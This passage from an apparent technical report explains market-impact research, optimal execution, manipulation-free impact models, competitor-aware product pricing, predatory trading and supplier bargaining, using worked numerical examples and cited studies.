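Most early measurements came from the private records of particular funds and brokers, so they might have reflected one firm's way of trading. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) avoided this problem by using records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that identified the trading desk behind each one. Sato and Kanazawa counted a desk's successive market orders (orders that trade immediately at the best available price) as one metaorder if they were all buys or all sells.

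Sato and Kanazawa estimated the exponent δ in the formula impact ∝ Q^δ separately for each stock with more than 100,000 metaorders. If impact grew in a straight line with Q, δ would be 1, while the square-root law gives 0.5. They treated the periods before and after the exchange's 2015 system change as separate datasets, which gave 2,299 estimates with an average of 0.489 and a standard deviation of 0.071. When they applied the same procedure to a simulated market in which δ was exactly 0.5, the estimates also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so nearly all of the variation between stocks could be measurement error.

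The exponent was also about the same for different traders. Across 1,293 active trading desks, it averaged 0.493. The estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.177, but the simulation produced almost as much variation (0.167).

These data ruled out two well-known theories, at least in Tokyo. Both derive the law from the behaviour of market makers. One assumes that market makers demand compensation for the risk of holding shares, and the other that they set prices so that a metaorder's average price is fair given what it reveals. In both, δ depends on how common very large metaorders are compared with small ones. That balance differs between stocks, but Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation between it and δ. Evidence from Bitcoin had already counted against the fair-pricing theory. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the square-root law held very precisely in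 the Bitcoin market in 2013, although metaorder sizes did not follow the distribution the theory requires.

The constant Y varies more than the exponent. It averaged 0.84 across Tokyo stocks and 1.5 across trading desks, so an operator can use the square root found in other markets but should measure Y in its own.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on Apple shares using Nasdaq's public feed, which doesn't identify traders. Vasaikar divided each day into 30-second intervals, looked for runs in which buying or selling clearly dominated, and treated each run of at least a minute as a metaorder. The first 20 trading days yielded 1,012 metaorders. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66, and Y was 0.69. Weekly estimates of Y over the next 158 days averaged 0.75.

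The Apple data are weaker evidence than the Tokyo survey because a run of buying usually includes orders from many people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one trader. Vasaikar acknowledges that this inflates Y, perhaps twofold, and gives 0.34 as a corrected value. The data still rule out a straight line and show a square root even in records anyone can buy.

### How long the impact lasts

Researchers disagree more about what happens after the last child order. Early work suggested that the price falls back to about two thirds of the peak and stays there, which would make it equal to the average price the buyer paid. A later study followed prices for several days and found that they kept falling. Maitrier and colleagues fitted the same pattern to their own data:

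remaining impact = peak impact × (z^0.8 − (z − 1)^0.8),

where z is the time since the metaorder began, divided by how long it took. If the fund buys for one day, 74 percent of the impact remains a day after it finishes and 51 percent after nine days. The formula implies that 32 percent would remain after 99 days, but that is far beyond what anyone can measure reliably.

The remaining impact is hard to measure because the share price also moves for other reasons. Over nine days, a stock with 2 percent daily volatility typically moves about 6 percent, while the remaining impact is about 0.3 percent. Estimating that impact to within 0.1 percentage points would take around 3,600 similar metaorders. A fund can collect that many, but a company that buys metal once a quarter would need about 900 years to collect them.

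### Information or mechanics

In Kyle's model, a purchase moves the price because it may reveal information. Other researchers think it does so mostly by using up the shares on offer, whatever the buyer knows.

Maitrier and colleagues found support for the mechanical view by randomly assigning real trades from public records to imaginary traders, keeping the trades in their original order. They treated each imaginary trader's successive purchases as a metaorder. For seven Paris stocks, with 20 imaginary traders and about 3 million metaorders per stock, impact grew as the square root of metaorder size, with Y close to 0.5.

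No market maker could have detected these metaorders, because they didn't exist. This is strong evidence against theories in which the market recognises a particular metaorder and responds to it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that individual trades carry information, since the trades were real and some of the people behind them may have known something. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that the results also hold when researchers scramble the true identities in the Tokyo data. It also mentions an unpublished 2010 experiment with completely random orders, which supported the view that uninformed orders have a similar effect on average. That experiment would more directly address the possibility that some traders were informed, but outsiders can't check the data.

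*The Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Bouchaud, 2024) summarises the best-known mechanical explanation, which starts from how much people would be willing to trade at each price. Suppose 1,000 shares are for sale one cent above the current price, 2,000 at two cents, 3,000 at three cents and so on. Buying 10,000 shares uses up the first four levels, and buying a million uses up about 44. A hundred times as many shares therefore move the price about eleven times as far, close to the tenfold increase of an exact square root. This happens because the supply curve gets flatter as the price rises. But when the theory lets new offers arrive over time, it predicts that a slow metaorder has less impact than a fast one of the same size. A tenfold difference in speed should change the impact by a factor of about 3.2, which is large enough that traders would have noticed it.

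*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) offers another explanation. Price changes are almost impossible to predict from past price changes, because traders quickly exploit any pattern. Bonart assumes this holds whether or not a particular investor is trading. If the investor's trades are unrelated to other price movements, the investor's own effect on the price must then also be unpredictable, like a random walk. A random walk's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so impact should grow with the square root of the number of trades. For an investor who trades on strong information, the same reasoning gives a linear response, as in Kyle's model.

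Bouchaud and colleagues object that a random walk's average movement is zero, however far it typically wanders, whereas the square-root law concerns the average movement in the direction of the order. They argue that a random walk can explain the law only if traders can tell roughly when a metaorder began, which is extremely hard when orders are anonymous. Bonart replies in effect that nobody has to identify the investor, because competition removes any predictable pattern that a steady stream of metaorders creates. On one reading of this reply, an isolated metaorder, placed weeks after the investor's previous one, should not follow the law. Bouchaud and colleagues think their firm's records show that it does, but say they need to check again.

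Maitrier and Bouchaud (2026), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, say there is no consensus on the cause of the square-root law. They take the law as given and show that many overlapping metaorders with decaying impact could produce most ordinary price volatility. A simulation by Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II*, supports their approximations. Another line of theory, including *Trading with market resistance and concave price impact* (2026), models informed traders who detect large orders and trade against them.

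Data from Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, provide evidence that information still matters. Traders there can use a special order that publishes its direction, size and duration and then trades every 30 seconds. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compares 465,000 of these announced metaorders with 4.3 million hidden ones. After adjusting for differences in how the orders traded, the announced ones had a peak price impact about 0.09 percentage points lower, and the impact that remained afterward was about 0.05 points lower. Other traders also posted more offers to trade against the announced orders while they were running. They may reasonably assume that somebody with a valuable secret wouldn't announce a purchase. But traders chose whether to announce, so part of the difference may come from differences between those who did and those who didn't.

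### Using a law without knowing its cause

The dispute is of limited importance to the fund. The square-root law estimates price impact from the order's size, the market's volume and volatility, and one constant. It held for over a thousand trading desks with different strategies, so an optimizer can predict an order's average impact without knowing who is on the other side or why they trade. It can also model the advantage of announcing an order as a measured discount, without modeling what other traders infer from the announcement.

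The cause of the square-root law matters when the optimizer trades outside the conditions in which researchers tested it. A fund with unusually good forecasts might face a more linear response than the average fund. It will also misjudge its impact from its own records, much as the metal buyer did in a boom, unless it randomises some trades, as *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models* recommends. A market such as rhenium has a few sellers who know their customers rather than a crowd of anonymous traders. Price impact there might still follow a square root, but the Tokyo data give no reason to expect it.

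### Dividing an order over several days

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) shows how to spread a fixed order over a fixed period. Buying faster costs more because of temporary impact, but it reduces the risk that the price will move for unrelated reasons before the buyer has finished.

Suppose the fund makes one purchase a day. Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the number of shares it buys each day, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the number it still has to buy afterward. If temporary impact is proportional to the day's purchase, the expected cost is

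E = fixed part + η × (n₁² + n₂² + …),

where η is the temporary rise in price per share bought in a day. The fixed part includes permanent impact, which costs about the same however the fund divides the order, provided it is linear. The variance of the cost is

V = σ² × (x₁² + x₂² + …),

where σ is now the daily volatility in dollars. Almgren and Chriss minimise E + λV, where λ measures how much the buyer dislikes risk. With T days available, the best plan leaves

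x_j = X × sinh(κ(T − j)) / sinh(κT)

shares to buy after day j. Here X is the whole order, sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and κ solves 2cosh(κ) − 2 = λσ²/η. A higher κ means faster buying.

This example uses the same order for a million shares at $50, with daily volatility of $1 and five days to buy. It leaves out the fixed part and sets η so that buying everything on the first day costs $210,000, the same as under the square-root law.

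| λ, per $ million | Thousands of shares bought on days 1 to 5 (rounded) | Expected cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | $42,000 | $1,095,000 |
| 0.021 | 299, 229, 181, 152, 139 | $46,000 | $905,000 |
| 0.105 | 501, 252, 129, 70, 47 | $71,000 | $570,000 |
| Extremely high | 1,000, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $210,000 | $0 |

A buyer with λ = 0.105 treats a standard deviation of $1 million as equal to a guaranteed cost of $105,000, and each day buys roughly half of what remains. The last row has no risk only because the model treats each day's purchase as instantaneous.

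Buying the same amount every day minimizes the expected cost, but it is rarely the best plan. Moving from the first row to the second raises the expected cost by about 9 percent, or less than $4,000, and lowers the standard deviation by 17 percent, or $190,000. A small shift away from equal purchases always has this effect, because the expected cost barely rises at first while the risk falls immediately.

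The fund can work out the whole schedule before it starts. Almgren and Chriss assume that past price movements don't help predict future ones, so the fund has no reason to change its plan unless volatility or temporary impact changes. Doubling the order doesn't change the percentage bought in each period, because both E and V grow with the square of the order. Almgren and Chriss point out that this seems wrong for very large orders, and suggest using a higher η for those.

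A more serious problem is that this model and the square-root law give very different estimates of how much a fund saves by buying slowly. Spreading the purchase over five days cuts its expected cost from $210,000 to $42,000 under the model, but leaves it at about $210,000 under the law, because there the impact depends on the number of shares and hardly at all on the time taken. A fund that trusts the law should buy sooner, at least until its purchases make up an unusually large part of the market, since waiting adds risk and saves little. For a metal, buying slowly may save money because recyclers and mines need time to expand. To choose a sensible schedule, an optimizer has to know how the price responds to the speed of buying as well as the quantity.

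### When a faulty model seems to offer free money

Suppose an engineer has read about the square-root law and programs an optimizer to assume that every order of q thousand shares permanently moves the price by 10 cents × √q. The share price is $100. The optimizer searches for a profitable plan and finds this one:

1. Buy 16,000 shares in sixteen orders of 1,000. Each order raises the price by 10 cents, so the optimizer pays $100.10, then $100.20, and finally $101.60. The average is $100.85.

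2. Sell all 16,000 in one order. The price falls by 10 cents × √16, or 40 cents, to $101.20.

The predicted profit is 35 cents a share, or $5,600. With a hundred orders of 1,000 shares followed by one sale of 100,000, it is $395,000, and nothing in the model limits the size of the plan. The optimizer predicts these profits without any information about the company, only because in its model small purchases raise the price more per share than a large sale lowers it.

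The profit comes from applying the square-root law to each purchase separately, when it describes a whole metaorder. Sixteen consecutive purchases by one buyer should raise the price by about 40 cents in total, not $1.60, and the buyer would pay about 27 cents above the starting price on average. If selling the shares gradually brought the price back down along a similar curve, the buyer would receive only about 13 cents above the starting price on average and lose around $2,100. *Market Impact* (2022) notes that the effect of single orders varies greatly with market conditions, even though the effect of metaorders is very regular.

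In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl define a round trip as a sequence of trades that adds up to zero, and a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. They prove that permanent impact that doesn't change over time must be linear in order size to rule out price manipulation. Otherwise, a trader can profit by buying in orders of the size that moves the price most per share and selling in orders of the size that moves it least. With a linear impact of 10 cents per thousand shares, selling the 16,000 shares would bring the price back to $100, and the plan would lose 85 cents a share. Temporary impact can have many other shapes, because it disappears before the next trade.

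Linear impact isn't enough to rule out profit from buying shares and selling them again if its slope changes over time. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at $10. Each share bought raises it by $1 in the first two periods, but trades in the third period have no effect. A trader who buys one share at $11 and another at $12 can then sell both at $12 and make $1. Buying q shares in each of the first two periods and selling them all in the third makes q² dollars. Huberman and Stanzl give a test for whether a model allows this. Let μ₂ and μ₃ be the immediate effects per share in the second and third periods, and λ₂ the lasting effect per share of a second-period trade (not the λ for risk). To pass, a model must have μ₂ and μ₃ that aren't negative, and μ₂ × μ₃ must be at least λ₂²/4. In the example, μ₂ and λ₂ are 1 and μ₃ is 0, so the model fails because the product is 0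 and the minimum is 0.25. A matrix version of the test covers any number of periods.

A company could easily make this mistake with a metal. If it estimates a steep slope for winter and a flat one for summer from a few noisy observations, its optimizer may plan to buy in winter just to sell at a higher price in summer. Huberman and Stanzl examined three published studies of price impact and found that the estimates in each also allowed profitable round trips under reasonable assumptions about trading costs.

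Jim Gatheral extended the analysis to decaying impact in 2010. Suppose that buying at speed v pushes the price up in proportion to v^δ, and that each push then fades with time t in proportion to t^−γ. Trading steadily for a time T moves the price in proportion to v^δ × T^(1−γ). For a fixed number of shares Q, the speed is Q/T, so the impact is proportional to

Q^δ × T^(1−γ−δ).

If γ + δ is less than 1, the model predicts that a faster sale has less impact. The optimizer can then buy slowly to push the price up and sell everything at the top almost instantly. One of Gatheral's conditions is therefore that γ + δ be at least 1.

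Combining two well-supported numbers could violate this condition. The square-root law suggests δ = 0.5, and the decay that Maitrier and colleagues measured suggests γ = 0.2. With these values in the formula, selling a hundred times faster cuts the impact by three quarters. An optimizer using this model would expect to make about $90,000 by buying the $50 million order over a day and selling it in a hundredth of a day. Both measurements may be right, but this formula is the wrong way to combine them. If γ and δ are both 0.5, T drops out of the formula, so the impact no longer depends on speed, as in the square-root law, but it then fades faster than Maitrier and colleagues found.

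*Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) shows that a model can satisfy Gatheral's conditions and still contain profitable round trips. But *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) proves that such round trips are impossible in one version of its nonlinear model, where the number of shares on offer grows with distance from the current price. It also notes that nobody has proved mechanical manipulation impossible in real markets, though it looks very implausible. If an optimizer finds a profitable round trip, the operator should stop it, because either the model is wrong or the trades could well be illegal.

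An operator can check for this fault by telling the optimizer that the factory needs no metal. The optimizer should then buy nothing. If it proposes a series of purchases and sales, and the operator hasn't given it a forecast of price changes, the response model is probably wrong. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) similarly proves that its model contains no profitable round trips, as part of checking that the model is consistent.

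Forbidding the optimizer to resell what it buys would stop the trading but wouldn't correct the model. Suppose the engineer's optimizer can only buy, and needs 16,000 shares. Its model predicts that it will pay an extra 85 cents a share with sixteen small orders, but only 40 cents with one large order. It will therefore place one large order, even though real traders split large orders to reduce their effect on the price.

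## Modelling suppliers and rivals who respond

A response model can fit years of records perfectly and then fail as soon as an optimizer starts to use it. Suppose a firm buys a metal from a single mine. The firm's marginal value is A − q, where q is the quantity it buys and A is 100 in an ordinary year but varies with the firm's business. Each year the mine quotes a price, and the firm buys until its marginal value equals that price.

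| A | Price quoted | Units bought |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 120 | 70 | 50 |

Every point lies on the line P(q) = 20 + q, so the firm takes this as its supply curve and applies the monopsony rule. In an ordinary year, it now orders (100 − p)/2 units when the mine quotes a price p. If the line were a true supply curve, the firm would buy 26.7 units at a price of 46.7, and its gain would rise from 800 to 1,067. But the mine quotes 60 again, so the firm buys 20 units and its gain falls to 600.

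The curve failed because it reflected how the mine set its prices, not what it cost to produce the metal. Each unit costs the mine 20, however many it produces, but the price rose with the firm's purchases because the mine charged more in years when it knew the firm needed more metal. The mine chooses p to maximise (p − 20) times the number of units the firm will buy at p. The best p is 60 whether the firm buys 100 − p units or half as many, so the new rule gave the mine no reason to charge less. A fire at the firm's casting plant wouldn't have exposed the mistake either if the mine's owners had heard about it, because they would have lowered the price and the new point would have fallen on the same line.

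In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people adapt their behaviour to the government policy they expect, so a statistical relation measured under one policy may not hold under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Here the policy is the firm's rule for buying, and the line 20 + q describes how the mine treats a price taker. To predict the price under a different rule, the firm must know the mine's unit cost and assume that the mine's owners want profit, which is level 4 knowledge.

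A measured curve is much safer to rely on in a market with hundreds of small sellers, because none of them sets its price by studying one customer. An operator should distrust the curve when there are few suppliers, when rivals have a reason to change strategy, when a purchase would take the market outside the range of past data, or when others have watched the optimizer long enough to predict its behaviour.

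### Putting competitors' prices into the design problem

A company that launches a product faces the same problem with its competitors. Suppose a toolmaker's new drill will sell 100 − 2p + r units a day, where p is its price and r is the price of the only competing drill. The competitor's sales follow the same formula with the two prices swapped. Each drill costs $20 to make, and the competitor charges $60 before the launch.

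If the toolmaker assumes that the competitor's price, r, will stay at $60, its own best price, p, is $50. But after the launch, the competitor's most profitable price is 35 + p/4, or $47.50, and the new drill sells fewer units than the toolmaker forecast.

The toolmaker can allow for this by finding a Nash equilibrium, where each company charges the most profitable price given what the other charges. It can also model a Stackelberg game, where one company moves first and knows how the other will respond. As the first mover, the toolmaker replaces r with 35 + p/4 before it chooses p.

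| Assumption about the competitor | Toolmaker's price | Competitor's final price | Forecast profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays at $60 | $50.00 | $47.50 | $1,800 | $1,425 |
| Nash | $46.67 | $46.67 | $1,422 | $1,422 |
| Stackelberg | $48.57 | $47.14 | $1,429 | $1,429 |

The Stackelberg price is higher than the Nash price because the toolmaker knows that the competitor will partly match a price increase. Ignoring the competitor's reaction makes the forecast 26 percent too high but lowers the toolmaker's actual profit by less than $4 a day.

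Shiau and Michalek, in *Optimal Product Design Under Price Competition*, apply this reasoning to problems in which the company also chooses the design. The optimizer has to

maximise (p − c(x)) × q(x, p, r) over the design x, the price p and the competitors' prices r,

subject to the engineering limits on x and, for every competitor,

d(competitor's profit) / d(competitor's price) = 0.

The competitors' prices are variables in the calculation, but the last condition requires each to be a price at which that competitor gains nothing from a small change. This is the Stackelberg version. The Nash version adds the same kind of condition for the company's own price and design, with the competitors' prices held fixed. Because the Stackelberg version has fewer constraints, the company's best profit is always at least as high as in the Nash version.

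Mathematicians call this kind of problem a bilevel optimization because the leader's optimization problem contains the follower's as a constraint. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to replace the follower's problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy. The shortcut is reliable when the follower's problem is convex. Otherwise, the conditions can hold at a price that is better than nearby prices but not the best overall, so Shiau and Michalek check each answer by letting every competitor search for a more profitable price. When they checked a solution that other researchers had published in 1990 for a pain reliever, they found that some competitors could have earned more at different prices and that the solution overstated the new product's profit by about 5 percent.

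A follower may also have several equally good responses. A supplier might earn the same profit by delivering in March or in June, even though the buyer badly needs the goods in March. The "optimistic" form of the problem assumes that the supplier will choose March, and the "pessimistic" form assumes June. Pujara and Sinha explain that the pessimistic form is harder to solve and that bilevel problems are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large one quickly.

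### Three products and a large forecasting error

Shiau and Michalek tested their method on the pain reliever, a bathroom scale and an angle grinder. The profits in the table come from simulated markets, and the pain reliever's market has only 30 customers.

| Product | Forecast with competitors' prices fixed | Same product after competitors react | Stackelberg design and price |
|---|---|---|---|
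| Pain reliever | $8.60 | $7.68 | $7.80 |
| Bathroom scale | $24.0 million | $13.5 million | $13.9 million |
| Angle grinder | $299 million | $244 million | $244 million |

Ignoring competitors' reactions overstated profit by 12 percent for the pain reliever, 79 percent for the scale and 22.5 percent for the grinder. Using the Stackelberg version raised actual profit by only 1.5 percent, 3.4 percent and zero, respectively. As with the drill, the error mostly affects the forecast. It can still be expensive, because a company that expects $24 million in profit may build a factory it can't pay for with the $13.5 million it actually earns.

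The method lowered the scale's price from $18.24 to $15.87 and enlarged its platform from 132 to 140 square inches. If the company had kept the original design and corrected only the price after the launch, it would have recovered roughly half of the lost profit.

The 79 percent probably exaggerates the effect of the launch itself. The model predicts that list prices for the four existing scales would fall from between $20 and $30 to between $15 and $18, a larger drop than one newcomer among four competitors would normally cause. More likely, the list prices were already well above the model's profit-maximizing prices, so part of the overestimate comes from a poor match between the model and the competitors. A designer can check this by solving the competitors' conditions without the new product. If the predicted prices are far from the real ones, the model needs work before anybody uses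 it to forecast a reaction.

The grinder result is even weaker. The demand model for grinders predicts that many customers prefer a higher price, perhaps because people in the survey took price as a sign of quality. All the prices therefore rose to the $130 limit that Shiau and Michalek had imposed, and they conclude that the data don't support the solution.

Shiau and Michalek also write that designers don't need to know their competitors' cost structures. But each competitor's unit cost appears in the condition for its price, so the designer needs at least an estimate of it. The designer can get one by assuming that the competitor already charges its most profitable price and working backwards. If that assumption is false, the estimate will be wrong. Suppose the competing drill costs $20 to make, but its maker charges $50 out of habit while the toolmaker charges $47.50. The calculation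 would give a cost of $26.25.

### When competition changes the design

A design optimizer could leave competitors to the sales department if they affected only the price. Shiau and Michalek, in *Should Designers Worry About Market Systems?*, work out when this is possible. Their answer depends on the weights that the consumer-choice model gives to a product's attributes and price. If all shoppers have the same weights, and each extra dollar of price matters equally, the best design satisfies

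value to the customer of a small change in the design = cost of that change,

with both sides in dollars. Neither the product's price nor anything about competitors appears in this condition.

Suppose a longer-lasting battery adds $5 to the cost of the drill and every customer would pay $8 more for it. The toolmaker should include it whatever the competitor does. Now suppose contractors would pay $12 more and householders only $2. The battery is worth including if most of the drill's buyers are contractors, and that depends on the competition. If a cheap competing drill takes nearly all the householders, the toolmaker should probably add the battery. If the competitor launches an excellent drill for contractors, the toolmaker may do better without it.

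Shiau and Michalek simulated two carmakers that choose an engine size, a gear ratio and a price for a small car, under four ways of organising the retailers. When all customers had the same preference weights, the carmakers chose the same design under all four. That design got 22.2 miles per gallon and reached 60 miles per hour in 7.1 seconds, while the retail price ranged from about $13,000 to $30,000. When customers' preference weights differed, fuel economy ranged from 13.5 to 16.9 miles per gallon.

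Most of that range comes from one strange case in which a single retailer controlled the whole market. It charged $304,608 for the small car because the demand model included a few customers who hardly cared about price. Shiau and Michalek point out that the model had no data near such prices. In the other three cases, fuel economy stayed between about 16 and 17 miles per gallon. So differences in taste connect the design to the market, but in this example the connection was modest wherever the prices were believable.

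Where customers are alike, the optimizer can choose features using a price list and one figure for what each feature is worth. Where customers differ, it needs level 4 knowledge of competitors and should allow for timing, because a competitor can change its price within weeks but usually takes years to redesign a product.

### How Texas power companies reasoned about their rivals

Both methods assume that competitors choose their most profitable response, but the Texas power companies differed greatly in how close they came to it. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, tried to explain the differences with a theory from laboratory games, under which players vary in how many steps of reasoning they take about one another.

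A zero-step company doesn't consider its rivals. In the Texas balancing market, it offers only what it needs to meet its contracts, whatever the price. A one-step company chooses the bid that would be most profitable if all its rivals were zero-step companies. A two-step company expects a mixture of zero-step and one-step rivals, and so on.

Among companies that take at least one step, those that take fewer steps ask for higher prices. Suppose a company wants to sell 60 megawatts beyond its contracts. For each $1 rise in the price, small generators will supply 5 megawatts more and large rivals another 10. A one-step company assumes that the large rivals won't respond, so it expects to lose 5 megawatts of sales per dollar and asks for 60/5 = $12 above its cost. A company that expects both groups to respond asks for only 60/15 = $4 above its cost. The one-step company will often lose the sale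 to a rival whose plant costs more to run.

Hortaçsu and colleagues studied twelve companies in 99 early-evening auctions between August 2002 and January 2003. They used each company's costs to calculate what it would bid at each possible number of steps of reasoning, then saw which bid came closest to its real ones. Size was the strongest predictor of how many steps a company took. The smallest company had about a 50 percent chance of taking zero steps and a 35 percent chance of taking one. Companies whose trading staff had degrees in economics, business or finance took more steps, and allowing for this weakened the link between size and steps. Large companies may therefore reason better partly because they can afford trained traders, though the staff data, from LinkedIn and similar sources, were incomplete.

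An outage at a large nuclear unit from 2 October to 27 November 2002 then provided a test. The state lost about 2,300 megawatts, and more expensive plants had to make up the difference. A $1 rise in price brings in less extra power from those plants, so each company's residual demand curve became steeper. A company that understood this would offer less additional power for each $1 rise.

The three largest companies offered about 73 more megawatts for each dollar increase in price before the outage, and about 26 during it. Adjusting for changes in their own costs and for lasting differences between the companies reduces the drop from 48 megawatts to 19, but it is still clear. The three smallest companies offered about 1.3 more megawatts per dollar both before and during the outage. They changed their bids when their own costs changed, so they weren't just submitting the same bid every day.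 Their offers were so small that the data can't rule out a drop of about a quarter, but can rule out one proportionally as large as the largest companies' unadjusted drop.

Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated their model without the outage period, then used it to predict profits during the outage. It explained 56 percent of the variation in those profits, compared with 25 percent for a model in which every company responds perfectly to its rivals.

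An individual trader still had little need for this theory. A trader who simply responded to rivals' three-day-old bids would have been out of date for the first three days of the outage, then caught up with more than seven weeks left. A trader who knew the rivals' plants and costs could have adjusted immediately.

The theory becomes much more useful for predicting behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that if the least strategic companies reasoned as well as the middling ones, the market's efficiency would rise by 9 to 16 percent. Past bids can't provide this forecast, because the companies had never bid that way. The same problem would arise if small companies all bought better bidding software. This is still level 4 knowledge, but it includes a rough estimate of how well each company reasons, along with its costs and incentives. That estimate comes from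 the company's size and needs no information about the trader on duty.

### Traders who watch a large order

Other traders can respond while a firm is still carrying out its order. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005) analyses what happens when other traders know that somebody has to sell.

In their example, two large traders each hold 8 shares at a price of $116, and every share that either of them sells lowers the price by $1. One trader gets into financial trouble and must sell all its shares, which are worth $928 at the current price. Based on its normal price impact, it expects to push the price down to $108 and collect $896. But the other trader knows about the forced sale and sells 8 shares at the same time. The price falls to $100, and the troubled trader collects only $864. The other trader then buys its shares back at the low price and ends up $32 better off than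 if it had waited, the same amount that its selling cost the troubled trader.

Selling therefore costs $64 instead of the expected $32. A response model fitted to ordinary trades would underestimate this cost by half, because nobody was selling ahead of a forced sale when those trades were made.

This behaviour, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen call predatory trading, depends on how many others are watching and how much money they have. When more traders compete to buy the cheap shares, they buy sooner and the price falls less far below its final level. Traders with plenty of spare capacity don't sell at all. If one of three equally large traders has to sell, the other two sell first if they have used at least half of their capacity, and otherwise buy at once. Ford's surplus palladium was a likely target by this reasoning, since traders knew about it and expected Ford to sell.

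Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite press reports that banks sold the same assets as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management when it was failing in 1998. An official report on the 1987 stock market crash also described institutions selling because they expected others to have to sell. Neither account measures how much the selling cost its victims.

More detailed evidence comes from ordinary orders in Sweden. In *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, van Kervel and Menkveld (2017) followed 5,136 metaorders from four large investors between 2011 and 2013, and the trades of ten high-frequency firms, which use fast computers to trade for their own profit. When an investor was buying, these firms at first sold to it, which made the purchase easier. If the order lasted more than about seven hours, they switched to buying. The average order took a little over four hours, so many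 would have finished before the switch.

The switch seems to be a response to the orders. Van Kervel and Menkveld found that the fast traders did not change sides in periods with similar market conditions when none of the four investors was trading. The fast traders traded in the same direction as an order most strongly when it turned out to be well informed about the share's value. A one-standard-deviation increase in this trading was associated with $4,480 of extra cost to the investor, or about 0.2 percent of an average $2.2 million order. But a well-informed order would tend to be expensive anyway, and van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that the fast traders caused the whole difference.

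The investors apparently noticed, because their share of trading fell by about half after the fast traders joined. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2018) examines a rule change that reduced fast trading. Afterwards, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but large investors' price impact fell, especially for those with good information. Fast traders seem to make small uninformed trades cheaper and large informed ones more expensive.

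That pattern helps to explain why metaorders on the Hyperliquid exchange had less price impact when traders announced them, since announcing suggested that the traders had no private information. An announcement can also attract traders with spare capital, whom Brunnermeier and Pedersen expect to help. A distressed seller should not announce its trades if the market has few other large traders and they are already near their limits.

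For routine orders, level 3 is enough if the firm measures its price impact while the watchers are present, since the measurement then includes their reactions. The firm should measure again after changing its habits. If it has always bought on the first of the month, suppliers may already raise their prices that day, so its purchase records won't show what it would pay on a random date. A forced sale or an urgent purchase needs level 4, because its cost depends on who knows about it and how much they can buy or sell.

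### Bargaining with one or two suppliers

When only a few companies matter, even perfect knowledge of their costs may not be enough to predict the price. *Bidding strategies for energy storage operators in a 100% renewable electricity market* (Abate, Keles and colleagues, 2025) simulated companies that store electricity in western Denmark. The companies took turns choosing their most profitable schedule given the others' schedules, until none wanted to change. This settled quickly with three or more companies, but with two the result depended on the starting schedules, and a typical summer day had several equilibria. Each company's best plan then depends on which equilibrium it expects the other to play.

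Negotiation adds another difficulty, because the two sides don't have to accept a quoted price. In the example of the single mine, the mine quotes 60, the firm buys 40 units, and their combined gain is 2,400. If they traded 80 units, the last one would be worth what it cost to produce, and the combined gain would be 3,200. They can reach this by negotiating the quantity and total payment together, but they still have to settle how much the firm pays.

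A common assumption is that the two sides evenly split their combined gain over their outside options, meaning what each would get if the talks failed. Suppose neither would get anything without a deal. The firm then pays 3,200 for the 80 units, or 40 per unit, and each side gains 1,600.

Suppose the firm's engineers also have a second design that uses none of the metal and would earn the firm 1,200. The deal then adds only 2,000 to what the two sides could get without it. If they split that equally, the firm gets 2,200 and pays 32.50 a unit. The second design saves the firm 600 even though the firm never builds it. The firm would lose this advantage if its optimizer reported only the best design. General Electric's rhenium-free alloy could have been valuable in the same way, even for engines that kept using rhenium.

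A second mine can help even more. Suppose it produces the metal for 25 a unit and would sell at that price. The firm could buy 75 units there and gain 2,812, so a deal with the first mine adds only 388, and the firm pays the first mine about 22.40 a unit. But if the two mines have learned not to undercut each other, the second mine might also quote 60. The firm would then gain only 800 by buying from it, and the first mine could get 35 a unit. The mines' costs are the same in both cases, so the firm needs to know whether the second mine would compete. That mine's past behaviour may be better evidence of this than its accounts.

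Often the firm doesn't know the supplier's costs either. Suppose a batch of metal is worth $100,000 to the firm, and the supplier's lowest acceptable price is either $40,000 or $80,000. If the firm can make only one offer, it can offer $80,000 and gain $20,000 for certain, or offer $40,000 and gain $60,000 if the supplier accepts. The lower offer is better on average if the chance of acceptance is above one third. This is still level 4, but the firm uses a probability instead of a known cost.

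Level 5 becomes useful when the firm can make another offer. A supplier that could profitably accept $40,000 may refuse because its negotiator expects the firm to raise its offer to $60,000. To predict the refusal, the firm has to estimate what the negotiator believes about the firm's deadline, alternatives and patience. The talks behind the memory makers' long-term contracts probably work this way.

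Even then, modelling the negotiator can't get the firm a price below the lowest the supplier would accept. With one mine and no alternative design, the firm could gain at most another 1,600 from a perfect model, compared with 194 if a second mine really competes.

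## Whether a capable optimizer must learn a market model

A supplier's costs or a rival's strategy can influence what an optimizer does even if nobody programs them in. An optimizer that learns from its own trades may do well without a model of these factors, or it may develop one without being designed to. There is good evidence for both possibilities.

### A wind-power company that learns which bids pay

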